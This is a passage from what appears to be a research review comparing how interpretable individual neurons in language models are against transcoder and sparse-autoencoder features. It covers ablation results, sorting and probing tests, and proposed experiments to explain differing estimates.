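One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes, after "an", words that start with a vowel. Removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four of the always-on neurons, while removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The six are mostly redundant, so removing any one did almost no damage.

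Other groups handle plurals, closing brackets, addition, and copying a name from earlier in the text. But groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers on only 10.3% of the new prompts. They explained the contributions of at least four layers on 8.7% of the prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Even these figures overstate how much the groups explain, since accounting for one layer doesn't account for the whole prediction.

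The remaining 90% isn't all evidence against neurons, because the search could have missed larger groups of individually clear neurons. It recorded only the five most influential neurons in each layer and limited group size. Shilov and colleagues say the unexplained prompts may reflect both the limits of the search and computations that don't depend on a few neurons. Most of the behaviours they illustrate are simple, though, and a clear account of how a model chooses "an" before a vowel gives little reason to expect an equally short account of how it decides to deceive someone.

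Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons related to apology and distress in Gemma 3 27B, on a prompt designed to provoke distress. They used another language model to filter for neurons that looked relevant. Their result shows that the model has readable neurons connected with a complex state, but not what fraction of the computation those neurons perform.

### Which comparisons isolate the metric

We can't tell why the verdict on neurons changed between the 1.7% and 90% estimates, because they used different models, description tools, units and standards for success. Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments are more useful because they score the same neurons in different ways. They compare neurons with the features of transcoders, networks that resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input.

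A sorting test treats a unit as monosemantic if a judge can tell which passages belong to it. Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but clearly lower when it used passages from across the full range of activation. Only the range of activations differed between the two comparisons, which makes this the clearest case of a scoring choice changing how neurons compare with learned features.

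They also compared replacement models, which swap each MLP for a sparse substitute. The neuron-based substitute kept only the strongest activations and passed them through a trained linear map. Transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but neurons had lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions. A researcher could therefore prefer either unit, depending on whether the aim is to match a layer's activity or the model's predictions. The KL comparison somewhat favours neurons, though, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoder training usually targets reconstruction. Without the map, the neurons did badly on both measures.

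In a third comparison, neurons got misleadingly high scores. In sparse probing for labelled concepts, the best single neurons matched or beat the best transcoder features in all eight models. Neurons averaged 0.856 and transcoder features 0.845 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.851 and 0.780 in Gemma 2 2B. When Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested 1,500 two-word phrases, transcoders scored higher, but neurons still averaged 0.988 out of 1. But the neurons could separate the test examples without representing the phrases. In the text that most activated each chosen unit, transcoder features fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time and neurons almost never did.

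Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. About two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 4B, a typical copy fired only about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. Some of the advantage of learned features may therefore come from leaving out a neuron's weaker activations rather than from finding a new direction. But this can't explain all of the advantage. Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons for the colour red, while the transcoder had cleaner features that each combined two to four neurons.

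In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tested neurons on *SAEBench*, the benchmark designed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two of the researchers also rated the neurons themselves. Neurons came close to SAEs. The results suggest that neurons don't need a specially chosen causal test to do well, although some of the neurons tested had their weaker activations removed.

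The other candidate causes have some controlled evidence of their own.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations or the full range (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Model, neurons, kind of test | Range of activations |
| MLP activations or MLP outputs (Arora and colleagues) | Model, task, score | What counts as a neuron |
| Integrated gradients or RelP (Arora and colleagues) | Model, neurons, score | Search method |
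| One description or several modes (*NeuronScope*) | Type of score | Describing method |
| Original or improved InceptionV1 (Cammarata) | Size, training data | Architecture |
| 1.7% in 2023 or 90% in 2026 | Very little | Model, tools, unit and standard |

Better describing methods clearly raise scores, as *NeuronScope* shows, but its method also uncovers polysemanticity that a single description hides.

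The best evidence that architecture makes neurons easier to interpret comes from an image model. Cammarata once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The original design still gave messy late layers when Cammarata retrained it, so better tools alone don't explain the improvement. The evidence for language models is less direct. Arora and colleagues suggest that gates and mixture-of-experts layers make neurons sparser. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in a mixture-of-experts Gemma model matched two-word phrases in 20.1% of cases, far more often than neurons in dense models. But Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models about equally clean, which is evidence against mixture-of-experts layers being the main cause.

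Pole-splitting is well justified mathematically, but this table contains no comparable experiment for it. Researchers could test it by scoring the same neurons whole and split, using equally detailed descriptions for both.

Researchers could separate the causes most directly by describing GPT-2 XL's neurons with a 2026 model and grading the new descriptions with the original simulation score. If the scores rose sharply, better descriptions would account for much of the change. If they stayed low while the same neurons scored well on output readings and ablation tests, the metric would be the better explanation. If the neurons scored poorly on all of these measures, the difference would probably lie in the newer networks. At the $0.046 per neuron that Choi and colleagues paid in 2024, describing all 307,200 neurons would cost about $14,000.
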